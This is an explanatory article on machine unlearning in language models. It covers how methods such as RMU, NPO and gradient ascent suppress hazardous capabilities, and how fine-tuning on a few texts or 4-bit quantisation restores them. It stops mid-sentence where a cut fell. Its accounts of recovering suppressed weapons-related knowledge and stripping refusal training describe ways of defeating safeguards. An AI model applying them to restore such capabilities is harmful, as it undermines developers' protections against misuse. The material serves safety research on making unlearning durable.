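# Suppressing a capability in a neural network versus making it hard to relearn

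## What it means to suppress a capability, and what it means to prevent relearning

Machine unlearning changes a trained neural network so that it behaves as if it had never learned some part of its training data. Interest in it began with privacy law, which can require a company to delete a person's records, and later spread to safety. For example, a developer may want a language model that can teach biology but cannot help anyone build a weapon. The ability the developer wants to remove is called the target capability. An edit can suppress this capability, so that the model performs badly on it, without making it hard to train back in, and many published methods achieve only suppression.

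Experiments on Zephyr-7B, a freely downloadable chat model, show that a suppressed capability can be easy to recover. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 64.4%, and a version edited with an unlearning method called RMU scored 29.9%. The researchers then trained the edited version for about thirty small updates on ten texts from a general-biology collection that excludes the examined topics. Its score rose to 61.6%, while its general knowledge hardly changed. Ten unrelated texts cannot have taught the model the answers to about four hundred more questions, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the edited model.

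### Weights, loss and further training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Those numbers are the weights, and Zephyr-7B has about seven billion of them. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on some data. For a language model the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each actual next token (a word or a piece of one), averaged over a text. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. At each step the computer works out the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

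$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for all the weights after $k$ steps, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Pretraining runs this procedure over trillions of tokens, mostly from the internet, and gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning starts from the trained weights and runs the procedure again on far less data, for instance to turn a text predictor into a chat assistant. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) further reduce the computing resources needed. They keep a large weight matrix $W$ fixed and train only a correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, so the adapted matrix is $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

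Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model with an unusual loss. A fine-tuning attack trains the edited weights further to restore the target capability, usually with an ordinary loss.

A developer cannot delete a fact from a neural network's weights like a row from a database, because individual facts have no unit of their own and share their weights with other knowledge (see the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026). The developer therefore has to specify the target capability with examples. The forget set is a collection of texts that represent that capability, and the retain set represents everything the model should keep. Any loss of performance on the retain set is collateral damage.

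### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the research uses the same test, the one used on Zephyr-7B above. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released 3,668 four-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are a proxy because a public list of truly dangerous ones would help attackers. Specialists wrote questions about the precursors and components of dangerous knowledge and about closely related topics, and they withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is some reason to trust the proxy. However, a high score does not show that a model could reason its way through an actual attack.

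The benchmark includes forget sets (for biology, the research papers used to write the questions) and retain sets of harmless material from the same fields. Li and colleagues got better results using Wikipedia text as the retain set, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still does this.

### Two properties of an edit

An edit has suppressed a capability if the model's accuracy on that capability, $A(\theta')$, is close to chance with the edited weights $\theta'$. Suppression depends only on the weights as they stand, so the capability counts as suppressed even if a little further training would restore it.

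Relearning resistance is a property of the training paths that start from $\theta'$. A fine-tuning run $a$, with its own data, learning rate and length, carries the weights from $\theta'$ to some end point $a(\theta')$. Resistance is the cost of the cheapest run that restores the capability:

$$R(\theta') = \min_a \{\,\mathrm{cost}(a) : A(a(\theta')) \ge \tau\,\}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the accuracy that counts as restored, and the cost may be measured in examples, computing time or effort. Because resistance is defined as a minimum, a successful attack gives an upper bound on it, while a failed attack shows only that this particular run failed. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) illustrates how much the result can depend on the run. With one optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps), none of the edited models recovered anything, but a longer run with a different optimiser brought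 an RMU-edited model to 0.999 on the same recovery score.

Two models can suppress a capability equally well and still differ in how easily they relearn it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares edited models with nearly identical accuracy on the forget questions and finds that their accuracy differs after the same relearning attack. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) therefore measures each model at release and again after separate runs of harmful and harmless fine-tuning.

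The clearest demonstration that suppressing a capability doesn't prevent relearning comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, with Korean as the target capability, and another of the same design on English alone. The English-only model is a never-trained reference model, the usual standard for true absence of a capability. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched the reference model's almost perfectly on both Korean and English text. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

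Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the reference model's outputs, and it learned Korean at roughly the same pace as the reference model. The outputs matched in every case, but the speed of relearning depended on the weights the copy started from. These models had only 100 million parameters, and the size of the gap may be different in larger models. Still, one such case shows that a model's current behaviour does not determine how it will respond to training.

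### Four states that look alike from outside

A model can retain a capability but refuse to use it because its developer trained it to turn down such requests. Fine-tuning has repeatedly removed this behavior from released models. As a comparison for the unlearning methods, Łucki and colleagues trained a version of Zephyr-7B to refuse questions on hazardous biology. It scored 27.9% on the WMDP exam, slightly below the RMU version. The scoring ignores refusals and takes whichever of the four answer letters the model rates most probable, so refusal training apparently changes those ratings too. A low WMDP score therefore cannot by itself distinguish a refusing model from a suppressed one.

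When a capability is **suppressed**, the model no longer produces the answers, though its weights still hold what it needs to produce them. Suppression differs from refusal inside the network. When Łucki and colleagues read candidate answers off the intermediate layers, the refusing model's were considerably more accurate than those of the RMU version, which stayed close to chance. That advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on ten texts each, which took the RMU version to 61.6% and the refusing model to 57.0%.

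**The information is gone.** Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer an exact definition. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine a world in which the true answer, and so the training data, had been different. If an edit removes the information, the final weights should come out the same in both worlds, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, with $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the original weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, the mutual information between edited weights and answer is zero:

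$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it by retraining edited models on some of the forgotten facts and then testing them on other, independent ones. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every method they tried. As a control, they retrained a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays on some of them, and it reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the rest, so the retraining was evidently not supplying the answers. They concede that an edit that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass the test even though all the facts were still there.

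A stricter standard than removing particular facts is that the model should be as if it had never learned the subject. A model can lose the facts and still keep vocabulary and habits from having studied the subject, which might let it relearn the facts quickly. Shankar and colleagues reserve the term "true forgetting" for equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set, and they conclude that none of the method families they reviewed achieves it. Someone who has the material can still teach it to a model that never learned it, but this takes as much training as teaching anything new. The problem with the edits above is that relearning takes much less training than that.

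### What the common methods push on

**Gradient ascent and gradient difference.** Gradient ascent is training in reverse. It moves the weights so that the loss on the forget set goes up, which makes the correct next token less probable. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight on keeping other abilities, and $\alpha = 0$ gives plain gradient ascent. The forget term has no natural stopping point, because the negative logarithm of a probability can grow without limit. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) ran both methods on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Perplexity, which rises as a model gives less probability to the actual text, went up by a factor of around $10^{72}$ on the forget set and at least a hundredfold on ordinary Wikipedia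 text.

Low recovery after relearning is a good sign only if the rest of the model still works, because a collapsed model can also appear resistant. Under a fixed relearning budget, these collapsed models regained about one point of accuracy at most, while an RMU-edited model that kept its general abilities regained 27.

**Negative preference optimisation (NPO).** NPO pushes on the same output probabilities and adds a brake. Let $r$ be the probability that the edited model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

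$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

with $\beta$ a positive constant. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start $r = 1$, the factor is 1, and NPO simply is gradient ascent. As $r$ falls towards zero the factor falls too, so the push fades as the answer becomes improbable. The brake is imperfect: Łucki and colleagues found that the model still broke down on WMDP until they added a retain term. Shankar and colleagues point to another weakness. Probability taken from one wording has to go somewhere, and some of it goes to paraphrases with the same content.

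**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU).** Li and colleagues introduced RMU together with the benchmark. It pushes on activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. Write $M_{\theta}(t)$ for the edited model's activations at a chosen layer on token $t$, and $M_0(t)$ for the original model's. The loss is

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|M_{\theta}(t) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|M_{\theta}(t) - M_0(t)\|^2$$

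where $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets its length. On hazardous text the later layers therefore receive something close to noise, and the model tends to write gibberish. On other text the activations stay roughly where they were. The edit touches only three layers. In Li and colleagues' own tests it cost Zephyr-7B one point of general knowledge, though the score on ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%.

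They suspected that such a local edit might obscure knowledge more than remove it, and they reported that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set undid the edit. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that, for related edits, fine-tuning on material from one WMDP domain also restores knowledge in the other. Cybersecurity texts do not teach biology, so it is more likely that the edit blocked both domains with one shared obstruction.

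**Circuit breakers**, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also act on a model's activations. RMU drives the activations towards a random target, whereas the circuit-breaker loss penalises their similarity to the original model's activations on harmful text until the two are at right angles. On harmless text, it penalises change. The method is meant to interrupt a harmful answer while the model is producing it, whatever the prompt. Łucki and colleagues thought this more promising than adding noise, but they did not test it.

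None of these losses includes a term for the effect of later training. Each evaluates the model at its current weights, so training on it targets suppression.

### Why open weights raise the stakes

A company that runs a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and can replace the model if an edit turns out to be weak. Li and colleagues had this case in mind for RMU, since the provider can apply unlearning immediately before deploying a model. They state that their method does not address relearning in open models. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) notes that closed models are also somewhat exposed if customers can fine-tune them, but the company runs that training and can inspect the data or apply the edit again afterwards.

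Anyone can download and retrain the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw or patch the copies that other people hold. The protection the weights have at release must therefore last, even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. An attacker can also try as many runs as they can afford without anyone watching. $R(\theta')$ is then the quantity that matters, and a low exam score at release gives very little information about it.

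Suppression still helps somewhat in this setting, because it stops people who download the model and only prompt it. But people often download open models to fine-tune them, and the ten texts that undid RMU were harmless biology. A laboratory that fine-tuned such a model on its own papers could well restore the target capability unintentionally and without noticing.

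## Why the smallest edit that switches a capability off is easy to reverse

A developer who suppresses a capability usually wants to change the model as little as possible, because other abilities depend on the same weights. *GRIN+* (2026), a paper on unlearning medical data, writes this aim as an optimisation problem. Let $\theta$ stand for the original weights, $\delta$ for the edit, and $L_f$ and $L_r$ for the losses on the forget set and the retain set:

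$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_f(\theta+\delta)-L_f(\theta)\ge D,\qquad L_r(\theta+\delta)-L_r(\theta)\le \varepsilon$$

The edit must raise the forget loss by at least $D$ to suppress the capability, and it may raise the retain loss by at most $\varepsilon$ to limit damage to other capabilities. The solution is the edit that meets both conditions while moving the weights the shortest distance.

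Few unlearning methods find exactly the smallest edit that switches a capability off, but common practice comes close. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that three popular benchmarks use peak learning rates of 0.00001 or below for unlearning, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B at rates up to 0.0003. Such low rates keep the change to the weights small, and adding a retain term to the loss limits it further.

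The retain condition also affects the direction of the edit. If the forget gradient $g_f$ points partly the same way as the retain gradient $g_r$, a step along it raises the retain loss too. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) therefore allows only steps that leave the retain loss unchanged to a first approximation. The best of those is the forget gradient with the overlap taken out:

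$$\delta \propto g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) caps the length of the edit instead of minimising it, requires a set amount of forgetting, and minimises the damage to what the model should retain. When forgetting and retaining conflict only a little, a step that simply improves the retain loss also forgets enough, but when they conflict more, the best step has to include some of the forget gradient.

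### What counts as small

The length $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. Two other common measures of size are the number of weights that change and the rank of the change, which is the number of independent directions in it. An edit can be small by one measure and large by another. Adding 0.001 to every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix changes 16.8 million weights, but the change has rank 1 and a length of only about 4.1. Changing a single weight from 0.5 to zero is also a rank-1 change, with a length of 0.5.

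Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works out exactly what one common type of rank-one edit removes. Suppose a component multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix $W$, and the edit deletes a single direction $u$ (a vector of length 1) from that matrix. The output then changes by

$$Wa - W(I-uu^{\top})a = (Wu)\,\langle u, a\rangle$$

The edit subtracts a fixed output pattern, $Wu$, scaled by how strongly the input $a$ contains $u$. Deleting each further direction removes another such term. If a capability reaches the output mainly through one or two of these terms, a low-rank edit can suppress it without changing anything that produced $a$.

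The derivation below measures size by length, which is the measure that connects most directly with gradient descent.

### Why the shortest edit recovers fastest

*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) proves that when a model fits all its training examples perfectly, the forget gradient and the retain gradient are both zero. Near such a point, the change in the loss comes from curvature. The following simplified analysis treats the forget loss as exactly quadratic and leaves out the retain set.

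$$L_f(\theta+\delta) = L_f(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

The Hessian matrix $H$ records the curvature in every direction. Along any one of its eigenvectors the curvature is a single number $c$, and moving a distance $s$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}cs^2$. To raise the loss by $D$, an edit in that direction needs the length

$$s = \sqrt{2D/c}$$

Any edit of length $\|\delta\|$ raises the loss by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}c_{\max}\|\delta\|^2$, where $c_{\max}$ is the highest curvature. Raising the loss by $D$ to switch the capability off therefore takes an edit of length at least $\sqrt{2D/c_{\max}}$, and the shortest such edit lies along the direction of highest curvature.

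An attacker now fine-tunes the edited model on the forget loss by gradient descent. At distance $s$ from the original weights the gradient is $cs$, so each step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the distance to

$$s_{k+1} = (1-\eta c)\,s_k$$

The added loss is proportional to the square of the distance, so after $k$ steps it falls to $D(1-\eta c)^{2k}$. A high curvature $c$ makes the edit short and also makes the added loss shrink quickly.

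Take $D = 2$, which cuts the probability of the correct next token to about a seventh of what it was, and a learning rate of 0.005:

| Curvature $c$ | Length of the edit | Distance left after each step | Steps to remove 99% of the added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 50% | 4 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 95% | 45 |
| 1 | 2 | 99.5% | 460 |

All three edits suppress the capability equally well. The edit along the flattest direction is ten times as long as the edit along the steepest, and it takes over a hundred times as many steps to reverse. When $\eta c$ is small, the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the edit's length.

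Whatever the shape of the loss, a short edit also leaves a working solution nearby, because the original weights are only as far away as the edit is long. After an edit of length 0.2, a fully capable model lies 0.2 away. The attacker does not have to find those exact weights, since any nearby weights that perform the task will do. A long edit puts the original weights far away, but other capable weights may still be close. Distances measured in real models are also an imperfect guide to how easily a capability can be relearned.

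Flat directions are plentiful. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) summarises the usual description of a trained network's Hessian as a few steep directions plus a very large, nearly flat remainder. But minimising the length of an edit does not favour the flat directions.

A low-rank edit can still move a network in directions where the loss rises steeply. *PLATE* (2026) trained a small network on images of the digits 0 to 4, then moved it along the steepest direction that each type of edit allowed. LoRA updates, which are low-rank, still included directions in which the loss on those digits rose quickly.

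### Small edits in trained models

Fine-tuning often changes how a model uses a capability without removing the capability. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using models whose workings they knew. They used a tool called Tracr to compile a short program into the weights of a small transformer. The program counted the letter *a* in a string, and they then fine-tuned the transformer to count the letter *b*. In some of the training data the two counts always differed by a fixed amount, so the model could keep counting *a* and add a constant.

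After this training, the model could no longer report the number of *a*'s. But setting a single weight to zero raised its accuracy on the old task by over 60%. Jain and colleagues call the thin layer of changes a "wrapper" around the old capability. They saw this recovery only in models trained on the correlated data, where a shortcut was available. They chose the weight using the gradient of the old task's loss, so removing a wrapper this way requires examples of the old task.

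The researchers also found wrappers in trained models. A model with about three million weights first learned several counting and indexing tasks, with almost no practice at counting *b*, and then learned to count *b* from correlated data at a small learning rate. Removing between 5 and 15 neurons restored much of its old performance and made it worse at the new task. The researchers also tried to remove a model's ability to count *a* by training it to give the count of *b* whenever the prompt asked for *a*. It relearned the correct answer in fewer updates than models that had never learned to count *a*.

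Their most realistic test used models with 91 million weights that wrote children's stories. The target capability was writing a story with a twist. In one version of the edit, the fine-tuning data asked for twists but contained only stories without them. Afterwards 12% of the model's stories had a twist, the same share as for a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. Both models then trained on stories with twists:

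| Updates | Edited model | Model without twists in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The edited model had a clear head start that disappeared with longer training. An automatic classifier with 92% accuracy counted the twists, so differences of a few points mean little.

Retraining did not revive the old way of counting when Jain and colleagues had fine-tuned the compiled model at a learning rate of 0.1, although even very gentle retraining revived it when they had used 0.01. This agrees with the derivation, since a higher learning rate normally moves the weights further. Another possible explanation is that the larger steps overwrote the compiled program instead of moving the weights along a flatter direction.

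In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) made a much larger edit, and the capability still returned. They took DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights, and fine-tuned it to label the names of people, places and organisations. They ranked its neurons by how strongly they responded to place names and disabled the top half. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it had risen to 0.915.

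The concept had been concentrated in the last layers, but after retraining it was strongest in earlier ones, often in neurons that had already responded to something similar. One neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" began to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus". If the remaining neurons can learn to represent a concept, the number of disabled neurons is a poor measure of how hard the concept is to relearn.

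The speed of this recovery is harder to interpret. The original model needed only three passes to learn the task, so relearning it in two may not be much faster, and Lo and colleagues did not compare it with a model that had never learned the task. In DistilGPT2, another small model, the same kind of pruning barely lowered the score.

Low-rank edits can now lower one ability with almost no effect on the others. In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) trained rank-2 adapters on Llama-3.2-1B to bring the probabilities the model gives to correct and incorrect answers closer together. Their loss penalises the size of the adapter weights, the number of large ones, and any effect on ordinary text, so minimising it is close to a direct attempt at the smallest edit. Accuracy fell by 0.20 on translation, 0.21 on common sense and 0.43 on working out which person a blank in a sentence refers to. Perplexity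 on general text stayed between 11.1 and 11.2, and the average score on 24 other tasks fell from 0.50 to 0.47 at worst.

A higher rank did not make the edits more effective. On common sense, rank 2 lowered accuracy by 0.21, while ranks 1, 4 and 8 each lowered it by 0.03. Fu and colleagues conclude that a capability occupies a low-dimensional part of the weights. But an edit can suppress a capability by blocking a single step in a long computation, so the edit's low rank may show only that a small change is enough to block that step.

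Fu and colleagues developed the method to study where capabilities sit in a network, which does not require a relearning test, and they did not report one. Their accuracy figures are therefore evidence about suppression only. The derivation implies that such edits would be among the easiest to reverse. This could be tested by fine-tuning both the edited models and a never-trained reference model on a few translation or common-sense examples.

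### How compression can undo an edit

A sufficiently small edit can disappear without any further training. People often quantise a model before running it, which means storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. In the simplest version, the software moves each weight to the nearest multiple of a step:

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

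Here $N$ is the number of bits, and the maximum is over a block of weights that share a step. The step is 1/8 of the largest weight with 4 bits and 1/128 with 8 bits. The 4-bit step is therefore about 16 times as wide, as *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) notes.

Quantisation rounds each weight to a multiple of a step size, so it erases the edit to any weight that rounds to the same multiple before and after the edit. *QUAIL* (2026) shows that there is a substantial chance of this whenever the edit changes the weight by less than half a step.

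Unlearning edits often change each weight by far less than the rounding step in 4-bit quantization. An edit of length 2, spread evenly over seven billion weights, moves each one by about 0.000024. In a block whose largest weight is 0.08, the 4-bit step is 0.01, roughly 400 times as large. If the weights are spread evenly across the rounding intervals, only about one in 400 rounds to a different value. Each of those weights changes by a whole step, so quantization leaves a sparse and much coarser version of the edit.

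Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on two sets of texts, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They ran gradient ascent and NPO with two ways of protecting the retain set. On average the edited models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and rounding their weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%. In one case on the books, it rose from 13% to about 89%. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. Two 4-bit methods that use sample texts to adjust the rounding gave nearly the same results as simple rounding.

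The scores on the retain set are good evidence that rounding was undoing the edit itself. Gradient ascent with retain training had lowered the model's score for knowledge of the retained news articles from 55.2 to 34.2. After 4-bit rounding, the score rose to 47.7, close to the 48.2 that the original model scored with the same rounding. Rounding normally lowers a model's ability somewhat. Here it removed both the suppression and the unintended loss of retained knowledge, as one would expect if the two rounded models were nearly the same.

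Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report a rise from about 13% to 54% on the news articles. They attribute this to their finding that the forget loss is much more sharply curved than the retain loss around the edited weights, so rounding error disturbs the forgetting more than it disturbs other abilities. This is compatible with the step-size explanation, since a short edit along a steep direction is easy both to round away and to disturb.

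The method that suppresses a capability most thoroughly can also be the least stable. *DurableUn* (2026) simulated rounding in LoRA adapters and found that rounding to 8 bits restored nothing, while rounding to 4 bits restored forgotten material for every method that had really suppressed it. Gradient difference had the best forgetting score, 0.008, but also the largest relative recovery, with 4-bit rounding multiplying its score by 18.9. That factor is large partly because the starting score is so low, and the restored score is still only about 0.15.

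Some edits survive rounding to lower precision. *KUDA* (2026), which changes the model's internal representations, kept its effect on WMDP at both 8 and 4 bits. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), verbatim recall of the news articles rose by less than five points after 4-bit rounding, to 5.8, while a reference model never trained on those articles scored 20.1.

Concentrating the edit in fewer weights is one way to make it survive. If the edit of length 2 changed only 10,000 weights, each would move by 0.02, or two steps in the example above. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) finds that a larger share of the edited weights move by at least half a step when the edit is confined to selected layers than when it is spread over the whole network.

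Zhang and colleagues tried something similar, applying a higher learning rate only to the parts of the network with the largest forget gradients. With one method, verbatim recall of the books then stayed at about 16 out of 100 after rounding, instead of jumping to 76 as it had before. But the change could also do severe damage. With another method, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

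Pruning can also undo an edit. Pruning for compression usually sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. If the edit consisted of small corrections to weights that hardly mattered to the original model, pruning removes the corrections and leaves the capability. Jain and colleagues instead chose weights to prune by their effect on the old task, but they got their result for the same reason, because the suppression depended on a few weights that the capability did not need.

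Surviving compression is much easier than resisting relearning, because rounding the weights uses no examples of the target capability and follows no gradient towards it. An edit that rounding reverses is certainly fragile, but a short fine-tuning run may still reverse an edit that survives rounding.

### Where the derivation can fail

The assumption that the forget gradient starts at zero matters least. Language models do not fit all their training text perfectly, so some gradient usually remains. If the loss rises linearly with a gradient of length $\|g\|$, the shortest edit has length $D/\|g\|$, and gradient descent needs $D/(\eta\|g\|^2)$ steps to reverse it. A larger gradient again makes the edit both shorter and quicker to reverse.

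Real losses, however, are close to quadratic only within a limited distance of the starting point. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) makes a similar argument about curvature and notes that the argument guarantees nothing beyond that distance. An edit that takes a model from good performance to chance could easily go further. The weights might then be on a plateau, where the gradient is too weak to guide the attacker back, or behind a ridge of high loss. In either case, even a small edit could be slow to reverse.

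The step counts also depend on the attacker's optimiser. Plain gradient descent cannot make up for a flat direction by raising the learning rate, because above $2/c_{\max}$ its steps along the steepest direction overshoot and grow. With a maximum curvature of 100, the limit is 0.02, and reversing the edit with $c = 1$ at that rate still takes more than a hundred steps. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) derives a bound on relearning time that depends on the ratio of highest to lowest curvature, but the bound assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks do not have.

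Most people fine-tune language models with optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight according to its recent gradients. In the extreme case, an optimiser moves about the same distance at every step however flat the loss is. The edit of length 2 would then take about ten times as long to reverse as the edit of length 0.2, instead of more than a hundred times. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) argues more generally that flatness slows only optimisers that ignore curvature, and only when the learning rate is too low for the flat direction. The table above is therefore a better guide to which edit is reversed first than to how long an attack takes.

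The retain set may decide whether a developer can use the flat directions at all. Let $c_f$ and $c_r$ be the curvatures of the forget loss and the retain loss along the same direction, and treat both losses as quadratic. An edit that raises the forget loss by $D$ then raises the retain loss by $D\,c_r/c_f$, so it is acceptable only if

$$\frac{c_f}{c_r}\ \ge\ \frac{D}{\varepsilon}$$

With $D = 2$ and a tolerance of 0.02, the forget curvature must be at least 100 times the retain curvature. A direction with $c_f = 1$ therefore qualifies only if its retain curvature is 0.01 or less. Because the edit along that direction is long, even slight curvature in the retain loss causes noticeable damage.

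The same condition can also help the developer. If the steepest direction for the forget loss is also steep for the retain loss, the condition rules it out, and the smallest acceptable edit has to take a flatter, slower route. But Wang and colleagues estimate the curvature ratio for individual weights and identify those with the highest ratios, which this condition favours, as the ones that make the forgetting fragile.

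## How relearning is measured

The step counts derived above assume an idealised loss. To find out how quickly a real model relearns, researchers have to fine-tune it and keep score. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, did much the same to himself in the 1880s. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and timed how long he needed to learn them again. His measure, called savings, is the share of the original learning time that he no longer needed:

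$$S = \frac{T_{\text{first}} - T_{\text{again}}}{T_{\text{first}}}$$

When Ebbinghaus relearned lists of syllables after a day, he needed about a third less time than he had needed to learn them originally. After a month, he needed about a fifth less. He still retained some memory of lists he could no longer recite, which a recall test alone would have missed.

Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut described a related effect in neural networks in 1987. They taught a network a set of associations and then trained it on new ones, which made it worse at recalling the old ones. Retraining on a few of the old associations also improved the rest. The later training had moved the shared weights away from values that served all the old associations, and retraining on some of them moved the weights back.

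Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, used relearning time to evaluate unlearning. They made small image classifiers forget either a whole class, such as one celebrity's face, or a hundred images from a class. Then they counted the epochs (passes through the forgotten images) the network needed to bring its loss on those images down to a fixed value. Gradient ascent gave 100% error on a forgotten face, the same as a network retrained without that face, but the edited network relearned it very quickly. The paper's own method, which adds noise to the weights, gave relearning times closer to those of the retrained network.

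The lowest possible score on the forgotten data is the wrong target, because a network that never trained on that data can still do well on it. In one experiment, a network retrained without a hundred particular face images misclassified only 15.3% of them, since it had seen other pictures of the same person.

### Steps, examples, areas and ratios

The simplest measure is the number of training steps. Let $\theta'_k$ be the weights after $k$ steps of a chosen fine-tuning run that starts from the edited weights $\theta'$. With $A$ for accuracy on the target capability and $\tau$ for the accuracy that counts as restored, the measure is

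$$T_\tau(\theta') = \min\{\,k : A(\theta'_k) \ge \tau\,\}$$

Golatkar and colleagues used a loss threshold and counted epochs, but the idea is the same.

Sample efficiency counts data instead. If $a_n$ is a fine-tuning run that may use $n$ different examples, the measure is

$$N_\tau(\theta') = \min\{\,n : A(a_n(\theta')) \ge \tau\,\}$$

Relearning is usually measured by the number of training examples it takes to restore the capability, or the number of tokens if the texts differ in length. A run can be short in one unit and longer in another. For example, the attack that restored hazardous biology knowledge suppressed by RMU took about thirty steps but used only ten texts, repeatedly. Examples are the better unit if an attacker would struggle to find data, and steps or tokens processed are better if computing time limits the attack. Tokens are also the usual unit for models whose developers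 filtered the pretraining data, since attacks on these can be long.

Many papers fix the length of the attack and report the accuracy afterwards, or the gain over the starting accuracy. The gain can be misleading. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, one edited model's accuracy on questions about historical dates rose from 31.7% to 33.7%, and another's rose from 25.9% to 30.9%. The first model gained less but ended with more of the target knowledge.

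The area under the relearning curve uses the whole run. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* adds up the excess loss at every step:

$$\mathrm{RCD}_K(\theta') = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[L_f(\theta'_k) - L_f^{*}\right]$$

Here $L_f^{*}$ is the loss on the forget set once the model has fully relearned it. The sum is in units of loss multiplied by steps, and it approximates the paper's exact definition, which is an integral over unlimited training. One can also use the error rate in place of the loss.

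For the quadratic loss of the previous section, the excess loss after $k$ steps is $D(1-\eta c)^{2k}$, so over an unlimited run the area is

$$\frac{D}{1-(1-\eta c)^2}$$

With $D = 2$ and a learning rate of 0.005, the edits along directions of curvature 100, 10 and 1 have areas of 2.7, 20.5 and 200.5. These areas rank the edits in the same order as the step counts of 4, 45 and 460. Computing the area requires no threshold, but the area grows in proportion to $D$, so an edit that pushes the loss twice as high gets twice the area even if the attacker undoes it at the same rate.

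The area also depends on the optimiser. The researchers designed an unlearning method to increase it, and the method worked with gradient descent on image classifiers. Lowering the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.000001 brought the scores closer together but left the ranking of methods largely unchanged. On an image generator, which they had to fine-tune with Adam, the result reversed. Adding their method to two existing ones lowered the area from 538 to 517 and from 530 to 507, so the generator relearned faster. They suspect Adam's dynamics caused the reversal, but the model and the task also differed.

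The last measure divides the cost of relearning by the cost for a never-trained reference model, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$:

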